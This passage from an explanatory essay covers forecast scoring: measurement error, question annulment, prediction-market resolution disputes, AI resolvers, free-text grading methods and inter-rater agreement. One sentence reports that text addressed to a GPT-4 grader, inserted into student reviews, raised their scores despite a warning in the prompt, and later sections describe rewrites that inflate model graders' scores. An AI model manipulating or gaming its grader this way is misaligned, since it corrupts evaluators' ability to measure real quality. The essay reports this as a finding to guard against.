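Meteorologists have the same problem, because they score forecasts against instrument readings that contain errors. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, explain that a proper scoring rule then favours whoever best predicts the readings, even if someone else better predicts the weather.

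Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, and the thermometer's error also has a standard deviation of 1°C, so its readings have a standard deviation of about 1.4°C. An honest forecaster reports the right average and a standard deviation of 1°C, while a rival reports the same average and a standard deviation of 1.4°C. The honest forecaster has the better expected logarithmic score when graded against the true temperature (1.42 to 1.52, where lower is better), but the rival has the better one when graded against the thermometer's reading (1.77 to 1.92).

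Errors in recorded yes/no outcomes favour less confident forecasts, just as graders who reject correct answers do. If 10% of the outcomes are wrong, a forecaster who believes an event has a 95% chance scores best on average by reporting 86%.

Naveau and Bessac compare two ways to correct a score for measurement error, such as a thermometer's. Ferro's earlier correction adjusts the scoring formula so that the errors cancel out on average. For a bell-curve forecast under the logarithmic score, it subtracts the variance of the errors from the squared distance between the forecast's mean and the reading. Naveau and Bessac instead average the ordinary score over all the temperatures that could have produced the reading. If the temperature is usually around 10°C and the thermometer shows 14°C, the true temperature is probably near 12°C, so they average over temperatures centred on 12°C.

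Both corrections give the right score on average. Naveau and Bessac prove that theirs never varies more than the other from one reading to the next, but to use it the grader has to know how the temperature usually behaves as well as how large the errors are. Averaging over yes and no applies the same method to an event that either happened or didn't. It has the same weakness, because someone has to supply the probability that the event happened.

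### What annulment does to forecasts

Many forecasting sites drop questions they can't resolve. Metaculus, for example, doesn't score questions it labels "Ambiguous" or "Annulled". A question is Ambiguous if it is unclear what happened, such as when news reports conflict, and Annulled if the facts are clear but its wording doesn't determine how to treat them.

Forecasters who expect this should change their answers. Suppose a question has a 30% chance of ending in yes, 50% of ending in no and 20% of being void. The expected Brier penalty is

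0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.5*p*²,

which is lowest at *p* = 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. A forecaster who reports 0.3, the actual chance of a yes, expects a slightly worse penalty (0.192 against 0.1875). The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the chance of yes *given that the question counts*.

Question writers sometimes intend for a question to be annulled. Metaculus has pairs of questions that ask how likely an event is if a condition holds and if it doesn't, and it annuls the question whose condition isn't met.

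Annulment is also harmless when it is equally likely whether or not the event happened, for example if a statistics office closes for unrelated reasons. A fifth of the yes cases and a fifth of the no cases then disappear, and the true chance of the event is 0.375, the same as the best report. But if the question is void only when the event didn't happen, the true chance is 0.3 and a report of 0.375 is too high. If it is void only when the event did happen, the true chance is 0.5 and the same report is too low.

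Metaculus warns that a question with no clear way to resolve as no can realistically only resolve as yes or be annulled, so a forecaster does best by reporting 100% however unlikely the event is. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay on the prediction site Manifold, describes how a market's creator could exploit this. The creator opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on yes. If no aliens come, the creator annuls the market on the grounds that nobody defined "aliens", and everyone gets their money back.

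The essay also describes a person who asks a market whether they would be happy with a virtual-reality headset, and cancels the question if the market persuades them not to buy one. Traders who correctly expect disappointment then earn nothing, while those who are wrongly pessimistic can still lose money, which makes the market too optimistic.

Annulment can also change a ranking even when everyone answers the same questions. Suppose 100 events each have an 80% chance, and 80 of them happen. Ann says 80% every time and Ben says 90%, so Ann has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.170). Suppose also that surprising outcomes are more likely to break a question's assumptions, and the site annuls ten of the 20 questions on which the event didn't happen. Ben moves ahead, with 0.099 against Ann's 0.107. He also looks well calibrated, because 80 of the remaining 90 events happened. If the site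 had instead annulled eight questions on which the event happened and two on which it didn't, neither average would have changed.

Researchers who drop unclear questions from their own tests run the same risk. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) set rules in advance for which markets its AI forecaster could bet on, but also dropped one market because its resolution rule was underspecified. That may well have been justified, but publishing the result both with and without that market would let readers see whether dropping it changed the result.

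### Did Cardi B perform?

Kalshi and Polymarket treated the same event differently in a dispute over the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. Both sites had let traders bet on who would perform. The rapper Cardi B appeared during Bad Bunny's show, dancing on a porch set with other celebrities, but viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing. According to *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026), traders had bet more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market, which covered other artists too, and the volume on Polymarket's contract was more than $10 million.

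Kalshi declared it ambiguous whether Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl and settled at the last price before it paused trading. Each yes contract, which would have paid $1 if she had performed, paid 26 cents, and each no contract paid 74 cents. CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) reports that one trader, who received $1,300 instead of $5,000, complained to the federal regulator. Kalshi told CBS News that its rules clearly counted singing and dancing as a performance, but not merely dancing in the background. However, it was unclear whether she had sung.

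Polymarket first resolved the question as yes. Traders disputed this. According to Front Office Sports (2026), some complained that the site had added "additional context" to the question only after the show. The dispute went to a vote, which had not finished when Cohen's report appeared.

The table shows how each way of resolving the question would affect a forecaster who gave Cardi B a 70% chance of performing and one who gave her 20%.

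| Resolution | Brier score for 70% | Brier score for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| No | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 0.26, simple formula | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.26, averaged over yes and no | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Annulled | none | none |

The 26 cents doesn't fit neatly into any one of the three meanings of a fraction, because Cardi B may have half performed, people disagreed about what a performance is, and nobody was sure whether she sang. The price probably also reflected guesses about how Kalshi would rule. Scoring forecasters against it would be a mistake in any case, because it would measure them against other forecasters' opinions. The Manifold essay also describes how, if a question resolves to its own market price, traders with enough money can push the price to 1%, hold it there and collect a profit.

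### Ways to settle a disputed question

The best-known remedy is to write precise criteria in advance, though this doesn't prevent every dispute. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between two people on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regular sales, and the two needed an arbiter. Defining both terms would have prevented most of the trouble. Kalshi had defined a performance, but its definition didn't settle whether Cardi B was singing.

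Question writers often clarify their criteria after a question opens. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 official clarifications in Polymarket's records. Metaculus warns that a clarification can hurt people who have already forecast under a different reading, and prefers to clarify questions that have not been open long.

Better wording may not prevent most disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes. The best model told the disputed questions from the others with 57% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from how events unfold. This is weak evidence, because the models may be bad at spotting ambiguous rules, and they didn't test human readers for comparison.

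Waiting resolves many disputes. On Polymarket, anyone who proposes an answer usually has to put up a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it in time. Nechepurenko found 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. Challenged answers can go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,323 of these votes in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. They found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the question could be settled, while 25% ended in yes, 19% in no and 2% in "unknown".

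Delaying resolution doesn't help when people disagree about what a word means. In the summer of 2025, Polymarket traders argued over whether the dark jacket, shirt and trousers that Ukraine's president wore to a NATO summit were a "suit", which no later event could have settled. Delay is also a problem in tournaments, because forecasters want results. Metaculus may correct a resolution after a competition has ended, but its policy is generally to leave prizes and placements unchanged.

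Voters with money at stake make poor judges. In March 2025, a Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that the vote settled on yes, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. They propose letting anyone who puts up a deposit appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take money from people who voted for a wrong answer. They acknowledge that this can't work for truly ambiguous questions, because those have no correct answer against which to judge the votes.

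*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) defines the outcome of a question as the fraction of a panel of arbiters who vote yes. Every question then has an outcome, even if it is badly worded or the arbiters disagree. A single arbiter on a panel of ten can change the outcome by at most 0.1, whereas under majority voting one vote can turn a no into a yes. The drawback is that traders have to forecast the panel's opinion, which may differ from the facts.

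The arbiters also need a reason to vote honestly. If they were rewarded for agreeing with the majority, they would vote for whatever they expected others to say. Freeman and colleagues build on a method that pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays them only if they agree, with a larger payment for agreeing on the less expected answer. Suppose the market indicates that 90% of arbiters will vote yes. Two paired arbiters then get 10 cents each if they both vote yes, and 90 cents each if they both vote no. An arbiter who concludes that the answer is no might still think that 60% of the others will vote yes. Voting no would earn that arbiter 0.4 × 90 = 36 cents on average, and voting yes would earn 0.6 × 10 = 6 cents.

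An arbiter who has bet on the question could still gain by lying. Freeman and colleagues show that a realistic trading fee can fund payments large enough to prevent this, as long as no arbiter accounts for too much of the trading and the question is reasonably clear. The last condition is a problem because panels are most useful for unclear questions. For grading AI forecasts, it is simpler to choose arbiters who have no stake in the outcome and don't know who made which forecast.

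For its most important questions, Metaculus names a person or small group in advance, called a Resolution Council, whose decision is final. This almost guarantees an answer and costs less than a large panel. But unlike a panel's vote share, a single expert's yes or no doesn't show how close the decision was.

Tournament organizers can combine these methods if they choose the rule for each case before anyone forecasts. For events that can partly happen, they need to state a scale, such as the number of plants closed. If the facts are likely to emerge later, they can wait until a fixed date to resolve the question. They can send disputes over meaning to a panel, and annul only questions that fail for reasons unrelated to the answer.

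### Can AI systems resolve the questions?

Resolving questions by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to give the work to language models. The task differs from forecasting. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) compares it to fact-checking, because the model has to find evidence about something that has already happened and apply the question's criteria to it.

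In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company FutureSearch had language models with web access write forecasting questions based on news articles and company forecasts. Other models checked each question for quality and ambiguity, and judged whether an AI system could resolve it. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained, all about events due by the end of 2025.

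In January 2026, three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcomes. They disagreed on 131 questions, for which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled five.

An expert forecaster carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the system had made four errors. It had resolved one question as yes instead of no, resolved another as no instead of yes, and failed to annul two of the three questions that needed annulment. Those three had to be annulled because the required data was unavailable, once because of a US government shutdown and twice because the named source didn't publish it.

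From this sample, the researchers estimate that the system resolves about 4.9% of questions wrongly (plausible range 1.6 to 9.8%) and that about 3.9% of its questions need annulment (1.1 to 8.4%). They compare the annulment rate with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. That is near the top of the estimated range, so the system's questions may well be better specified than those on Metaculus. But they covered less than three months, and questions about the more distant future leave more time for something to happen that forces an annulment.

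The missed annulments are the more worrying result. If 3.9% of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, the system should have annulled about 58, but it annulled five. All five decisions came from the tiebreaker, which received only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed that source.

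The agents also had trouble establishing that something did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Answering it requires searching the official database, but most agents can't reliably fill in search forms. The Gemini agents found no news of such additions and got the answer wrong. A lack of news is good evidence that a major event, such as an attack on a country, didn't happen, but it is weak evidence that a bureaucratic one didn't.

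Wen and colleagues tested five models on harder cases, 259 disputed Polymarket questions that later received a final ruling. They told the models to use only information from before the ruling. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the ruling on 89.6% of the questions, and the worst on 71.4%. The models' search results may still have included later news reports, which would inflate these figures. A model can also agree with a ruling and be wrong, as it would have been if it agreed with the vote on Ukraine's mineral deal.

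Human checking is practical if it focuses on the questions most likely to have been resolved wrongly. The expert in the FutureSearch study needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with help from AI. At that rate, resolving all 1,499 questions by hand would take about 325 hours, while resolving the 131 on which the agents disagreed would take about 28. Checking only those would miss any mistake shared by all three agents, so a person should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers. A separate agent could check whether the required source published an answer to each question.

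## Can a long written forecast or explanation be scored as a whole?

An intelligence estimate can make dozens of linked predictions and give reasons for each. Chandak and colleagues left such long forecasts out of their study because it was unclear how to grade them. A grader can split the text into claims, but the score then depends on who lists them, as the 2007 estimate on Iraq showed. Several research groups have instead compared a whole text with a reference text. They tested their methods mainly on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, but these could also work for forecasts if someone writes a reference report after the event.

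### Scoring a text point by point

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, designed a way to grade students' reviews of each other's homework. The reference is the instructor's own review of the same homework. Their method, ElicitationGPT, has five steps:

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of several students' work on one assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the proof is correct".
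2. The model codes each instructor review as agreeing with a point, disagreeing with it or not mentioning it.
3. The share of instructor reviews that agree with a point becomes its prior, the probability that someone would give it without having read the homework.
4. The model codes the student's review in the same way.
5. A proper scoring rule compares the student's position on each point with the instructor's, and a program combines the scores, for example by averaging them.

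The scoring rule gives more credit for being right about something unusual. Let *p* be the prior of a point, with *p* at most ½.

| Position in the text | Score if the point is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | ½ − *p* ÷ 2(1 − *p*) |
| Disagrees | 0 | ½ + *p* ÷ 2(1 − *p*) |
| Doesn't mention it | ½ | ½ |

For points with a prior above ½, "agrees" and "disagrees" swap roles, as do "true" and "false". (The table follows the version of the rule in a later paper by Lu and colleagues. Wu and Hartline's definition has the two scores for wrong claims the other way round, which would let someone who knew nothing beat ½ by guessing the more common answer.)

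Suppose Ann and Ben each write a page about a coming election, and the grader has reports on ten earlier elections. The governing party lost seats in eight of them, turnout fell in five, and in two, coalition talks took more than two months. This time the governing party loses seats, turnout rises, and the talks take three months.

| Point | Prior | True? | Ann's forecast | Score | Ben's forecast | Score |
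|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing party loses seats | 0.8 | yes | agrees | 0.625 | agrees | 0.625 |
| Turnout falls | 0.5 | no | no mention | 0.5 | agrees | 0 |
| Talks take over two months | 0.2 | yes | agrees | 1 | no mention | 0.5 |
| Average | | | | 0.71 | | 0.38 |

Both get a little credit for predicting the usual loss of seats, and Ann gets much more for predicting the unusually long talks. A blank page would score 0.5.

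Wu and Hartline prove that students who haven't read the homework can't expect to score better than "I don't know", however they word their reviews and however badly the model codes them. The model turns each review into a fixed set of positions, and no fixed set beats the priors on average across the instructor's reviews. The guarantee is weaker for forecasts because the priors come from the past. For example, if long coalition talks have become more common, a writer who knows only that can beat the old prior.

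The reference may also not mention a point. Wu and Hartline treat a point that an instructor's review doesn't mention as approved, which makes sense for homework but not for events. Lu and colleagues average the scores the point would get if true and if false, weighted by the prior probability of each. Under the rule above, this average is always ½, so the point doesn't help or hurt anyone.

### Writers who are unsure

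ElicitationGPT assumes that writers either know the truth about a point or know nothing beyond its prior. This is reasonable for someone who has checked a proof, but forecasters usually have only partial knowledge.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of long coalition talks, and the prior is 20%. Writing that the talks *will* be long has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.375 = 0.56. Not mentioning them scores 0.50, and writing that they will be short has an expected score of 0.44. The forecaster therefore does best by flatly predicting something they think probably won't happen.

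A better rule for forecasts would use a probability for each point, either stated by the forecaster or inferred from the text. The score could then be the improvement in Brier score over the prior:

(prior − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is now the forecaster's probability, and *x* is 1 if the point is true and 0 if it is false. The forecaster can't change the first term, so the rule is still proper. If Ann had given long talks a 60% chance, she would have earned 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. Leaving a point out earns 0, and so does repeating the prior. This removes the reward for padding a forecast with safe claims, since a 95% forecast of something that happens 95% of the time earns nothing.

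A forecaster still gets no credit for foreseeing something new if the list of points comes only from earlier reports. And if two points nearly always go together, one good insight counts twice. Wu and Hartline had this problem when their model listed the same topic several times under different names, which added noise to the scores.

### The test on student reviews

Wu and Hartline tested ElicitationGPT, using GPT-4, on 628 reviews by 59 students in three university courses. They ranked the students in each course by average ElicitationGPT score and compared that ranking with one based on the instructor's scores for the reviews and another based on the students' overall grades.

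The most consistent version scored only the two topics with the most points, which left out easy remarks about things like length. Its rank correlations with the instructor's scores were 0.65, 0.65 and 0.63 in the three courses. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 for a score, the correlations were higher in two courses (0.84 and 0.73) but lower in the third (0.43).

ElicitationGPT's scores also matched the overall grades better than the instructor's scores for the same reviews (0.65, 0.63 and 0.59 in the three courses, against 0.55, 0.48 and 0.47). Wu and Hartline take this as a sign that its scores are less noisy than the instructor's. But the courses had only 23, 24 and 12 students, so these gaps could easily be due to chance.

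Scores obtained by asking a model directly can also be manipulated. When the researchers inserted text addressed to the grader into the reviews, GPT-4's scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale, even though the prompt warned of such attempts.

### Fitting the rule to human scores

Averaging treats every point as equally important, but readers of a political forecast probably care more about who governs than about turnout. The Aligned Scoring Rule of Lu and colleagues can capture such differences because it is the proper rule that best fits a set of human scores. For each point, the researchers fit six numbers, one for each combination of the writer's three possible positions and the two possible true answers. They allow only values that keep the rule proper and the total score within fixed limits. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best fit without getting stuck on one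 that is only better than its neighbors.

On reviews from two of the same courses, the fitted scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's, compared with 0.29 for the simple average. In one assignment, the rule gave little weight to whether the work was well structured and much more to whether its logic was correct. But each assignment had only about 23 reviews, and the rule had six numbers to fit for every point, so some of the improvement may be overfitting.

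A rule fitted to a model grader's scores got a similar correlation (0.71). The fitted rule is proper, even though the grader's scores aren't. Fitting such a rule could be a low-effort way to decide how much each point in a forecast should count, though people should still check the weights.

### Credit only for added information

Polishing a forecast's style adds no information about the future, so it shouldn't raise the score. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, build this requirement into the score with mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another.

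Suppose half of all governments fall within a year, and a forecaster who predicts a fall half the time is right in 80% of cases. The forecaster then correctly predicts a fall in 40% of all cases, compared with 25% if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated. The other three combinations of forecast and outcome also differ from 25% by 15 percentage points each. One version of mutual information is half the sum of these four differences, which is 0.30 here.

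Rewording the forecasts leaves the score at 0.30. Reversing a quarter of them at random lowers it to 0.15, and predicting a fall every time lowers it to 0. By the data-processing inequality, no rewriting can raise the score unless the writer learns something new about the outcomes.

Mutual information would also give 0.30 to a forecaster who always predicted the opposite, because a reader who knew this could reverse every forecast. The practical version that Xu and colleagues recommend avoids this by having a model split the reference into single statements and judge whether the text supports each one. The model then does the same with a reference from an unrelated task, and the score depends on the difference between the two results.

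For example, a forecast might support 6 of 10 statements in a report on the election being forecast and 2 of 10 in a report on a different election, for a difference of 0.4. Adding a generic sentence about difficult negotiations might raise the counts to 7 and 3, which leaves the difference unchanged. If the second report covers another country, a forecaster can increase the difference by stating well-known facts about the country in the forecast, so a report on an earlier election in the same country would be a better choice.

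Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of score in three ways on seven datasets. First, they measured how well each score correlated with human ratings, which four of the datasets included. Second, they checked whether the score fell when they made a text less informative, for example by deleting every other sentence. Third, they checked whether it stayed level or fell when they changed a text in ways meant to raise the score without adding information, such as rewording it or adding filler.

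| Type of score | Correlation with human ratings | Failures in 37 tests with less informative texts | Failures in 30 tests for inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four model graders | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| Mutual information, word by word | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Mutual information, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Mutual information, single statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

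The model graders agreed best with people, but their scores were easy to inflate. On all three peer-review datasets, each grader gave higher scores when a rewrite made every claim stronger, which would encourage forecasters to overstate their claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of these graders, but it also supplied the judgments for the statement-by-statement score, which none of the changes inflated. That score therefore resists inflation because of how it uses the model's judgments, not because it uses a better model.

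Passing the third test is not enough, because a score that never changed would always pass it. The whole-text version passed all 30 of those tests but often failed to detect missing information. Random noise also makes a rise in the score harder to see, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are noisy. They also used a fixed set of changes, whereas a model in training could search for new ones that raise the score.

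None of the seven datasets contains forecasts, and the statement-by-statement score does not account for stated probabilities. This score would be most useful as a check on padding and style, alongside a proper score for the probabilities.

### Predicting a research paper

One benchmark, *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), grades free-text predictions of some length. A model receives the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced a new scientific paper, and predicts the new paper's title and abstract. This is easier than real forecasting, since nobody knows in advance which papers will influence a future one.

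A model grader then rates how similar the predicted abstract is to the actual one from 1 to 10, a measure called LACER. The grader is given five series of examples to illustrate the scale. In each series, an abstract from one of the influential papers scores 1 and a paraphrase of the real abstract scores 10. GPT-5 wrote the examples in between by changing one aspect at a time, such as the method or the task.

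One real paper describes a way to detect unanswerable questions by finding a direction in a language model's internal activity. An agent based on GPT-5 scored 9 for predicting a paper on "Answerability Directions", while GPT-4o scored 4 for predicting a general system for handling questions with false assumptions.

To validate LACER, five of the researchers ranked sets of abstracts by hand. For each of ten papers, they ordered ten predicted or earlier abstracts by similarity to the real one. LACER agreed with their rankings about as well as they agreed with each other. Both levels of agreement were between 0.53 and 0.57 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Older measures of text similarity reached only 0.27 to 0.40. This is encouraging, but ten papers is a small sample, and the researchers who ranked the abstracts had also designed the measure.

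The numbers on the scale are harder to interpret than the rankings. One of the influential papers, submitted unchanged, scored 4.3 on average, although a score of 1 was supposed to represent such a paper. The best system averaged 5.9, only about 1.6 points higher. The order of the best systems also depended on the grader. On a sample of 1,000 papers, GPT-5 ranked first among the eight models tested when it did the grading itself, but fourth when Claude Opus 4.5 did.

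LACER also has the same flaw as average credit for near misses. If a model assigns some probability to each of three directions the paper could take, it may get the highest expected score by describing a blend of all three, even if it assigns no probability to that blend. Graders could instead ask for several abstracts, each with a probability, and compute a kernel score using LACER ratings (scaled down if necessary) as the similarities.

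### Grading the reasons behind a forecast

Long forecasts usually include an explanation, which may show how good the forecaster is before anyone knows the outcome. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from a US government-funded tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers, such as using statistics from past cases, oversimplifying and expressing extreme confidence. A statistical model then combined the markers into one score.

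For single forecasts, the score had a correlation of only 0.19 with accuracy relative to other recent forecasts on the same question. For forecasters with at least ten explained forecasts in a season, the correlation with their average accuracy was 0.51, because averaging removes much of the luck. Older text-analysis methods reached 0.06 and 0.39 for the same two comparisons. A track record is still a better guide where one exists. Forecasters' accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the previous season, and of 0.55 with the markers.

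The markers are more useful for finding bad forecasts than good ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. The lowest-scoring group was 0.13 Brier points worse than the other recent forecasts, while the third-lowest was only 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved very little across the groups above that.

People's ratings of 5,190 of the explanations correlated less with the accuracy of single forecasts (0.07) than the markers did (0.23). Raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length had almost no relationship with accuracy. But the comparison wasn't quite equal, because only GPT-4o was given the forecaster's probability. It may also have had information about how the events turned out.

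The questions in a second dataset resolved after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the outcomes. The markers did nearly as well as before, with correlations of 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so memory explains little of their success. This time, human ratings did slightly better than the markers for single forecasts (0.19) but still worse for forecasters (0.33).

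All these results are correlations. Forecasters may invent their reasons after making their forecasts, and a model trained to score well on the markers could learn the style without forecasting any better.

Chi and colleagues grade explanations by comparing them with what happened. After an event, AI agents gather news reports and build a graph of the developments that led to the outcome. A forecaster can submit a similar graph in advance. The researchers then measure how many of the five most important developments the forecaster's graph includes, with dates correct to within a week, and how many of its sources the agents also gathered afterwards.

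When models could search for news and had to build a graph, their correct forecasts included 10.8% of the key developments and their incorrect ones included 8.0%. The gap was larger for sources. In correct forecasts, 62.6% of the cited sources also appeared in the later collection, compared with 48.0% in incorrect ones. But building a graph did not make the forecasts more accurate. Models that could only search were right 68.8% of the time, and those that also built graphs were right 64.4% of the time.

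The reference graphs are unreliable, so a forecaster can lose credit for leaving out something that never happened. Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 developments they checked, and rejected 23% because the development was invented, had the wrong date or didn't match its source.

### Should good reasoning count when the forecast fails?

Over many questions, a proper score already allows for the bad luck of a careful forecaster when something unlikely happens. Extra credit for the reasoning would correct for that bad luck twice, even if a bad score on one question seems harsh.

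Adding a bonus for writing quality to the Brier score could make the score improper. Suppose a grader treats extreme confidence as a flaw and gives a bonus worth 0.05 Brier points to forecasts below 95%. A forecaster who believes 98% can get the bonus by reporting 94%, which worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.04², or 0.0016. A bonus that ignored the stated probability would avoid this problem, but the ranking would still mix forecasting skill with writing skill.

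It is better to publish a separate grade for reasoning, as Chi and colleagues do. This grade is most useful when few outcomes are known, because it can help people decide which forecasts to check or whom to trust. For expert judgments that no event will settle, it may be the only grade available.

Some reasons are also predictions, so they can earn credit in the forecast score. Suppose a forecaster expects a government to fall because a small party will leave the coalition in March, and gives each event its own probability. If the party leaves but the government survives, the forecaster scores well on the party's departure and badly on the government's fall.

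## How closely do human graders agree with one another?

Researchers usually judge a model grader by how closely its grades match people's, but people often grade the same answer differently. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams in German law on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the grades were within one point of the exam's mean grade.

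The gap between the highest and lowest grades tends to grow with the number of graders, so it exaggerates how far apart two typical graders are. If the grades for each exam follow a bell curve, a gap of 6.47 among 23 graders corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and two graders picked at random would differ by about 1.9 points on average. That difference is still large on a scale where the lowest passing grade covers only the points from 4 to 6.

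### Agreement beyond chance

If Eva and Max each mark the same 100 forecasts right or wrong, the simplest measure of their agreement is the share of forecasts they mark the same way. But they would agree on about half the forecasts even if they both tossed coins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

| | Max: right | Max: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva: right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
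| Eva: wrong | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 forecasts. If they had handed out the same numbers of grades at random, both would have said "right" 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time and "wrong" 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, so they would have agreed on 50%. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

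The same raw agreement can give a much lower kappa when most forecasts are wrong. Suppose Eva and Max both accept 5 forecasts and reject 75, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They still agree on 80, but each now accepts only 15%, so they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% by chance, and kappa falls to 0.22.

The low kappa is informative, though it can look like a flaw in the statistic. When one of the two graders accepts a forecast, the other accepts it only one time in three, so their grades are weak evidence of which forecasts came true. When one rejects a forecast, the other also rejects it 88% of the time. Publishing these two rates with kappa shows where the graders disagree. Kappas from different sets of questions are hard to compare if the share of right answers differs.

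Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which doesn't suit partial credit. In the next table, Eva and Max use three grades.

| | Max: wrong | Max: partly right | Max: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva: wrong | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Eva: partly right | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Eva: right | 2 | 8 | 20 |

The graders give identical grades 64% of the time, when chance would produce 34%, so plain kappa is 0.45. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight and compares the weighted total with what chance would produce. If the weight is the square of the distance between the grades, a one-step disagreement counts as 1 and a two-step disagreement as 4. The total is then 32 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 48, while chance would produce 138, so weighted kappa is 1 − 48 ÷ 138 = 0.65. If a two-step disagreement counts as only 2, weighted kappa is 0.56. A published kappa for graded answers therefore means little unless the researchers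 state the weights.

Cohen's kappa compares two graders who have marked the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even if each has marked only some of the answers:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two grades for the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two grades drawn at random from all the grades, whoever gave them. As with weighted kappa, the researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For the first table, alpha is also 0.60.

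For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders.

### Harsh graders and inconsistent graders

Two graders can differ from a third by the same amount for different reasons. In this table, Ida joins Eva and Max in scoring four answers, each out of 100.

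| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Max | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Ida | 60 | 50 | 80 | 70 |

Max and Ida both differ from Eva by 10 points on every answer. Max always scores lower, so he ranks the answers exactly as Eva does, and adding 10 points to his scores removes the difference. Ida scores half the answers higher than Eva and half lower, so her average is the same as Eva's and adding a fixed number of points to her scores wouldn't help. Averaging several graders' scores reduces random differences like Ida's, but it can't remove harshness that all the graders share.

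One version of the intraclass correlation ignores differences in how harshly people grade. It is 1 for Eva and Max and 0.60 for Eva and Ida. Another version counts those differences as disagreement, and it is only 0.77 for Eva and Max. The ordinary correlation coefficient also ignores harshness, so a model grader could correlate perfectly with people and still score every answer 10 points too low.

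Harshness doesn't change the ranking in this example if Max scores everyone. But if Max scores one team and Eva scores another, Max's team loses 10 points through bad luck. Harshness can also change which answers pass. With a pass mark of 50, Eva passes all four answers and Max fails one. Tournament organizers can estimate each grader's harshness by having them all score the same set of answers.

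### From 94% to 7% for the same futurist

Graders can disagree far more when they also use different rules. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted what life would be like in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 115 of these predictions as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He had given himself even higher marks earlier that year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

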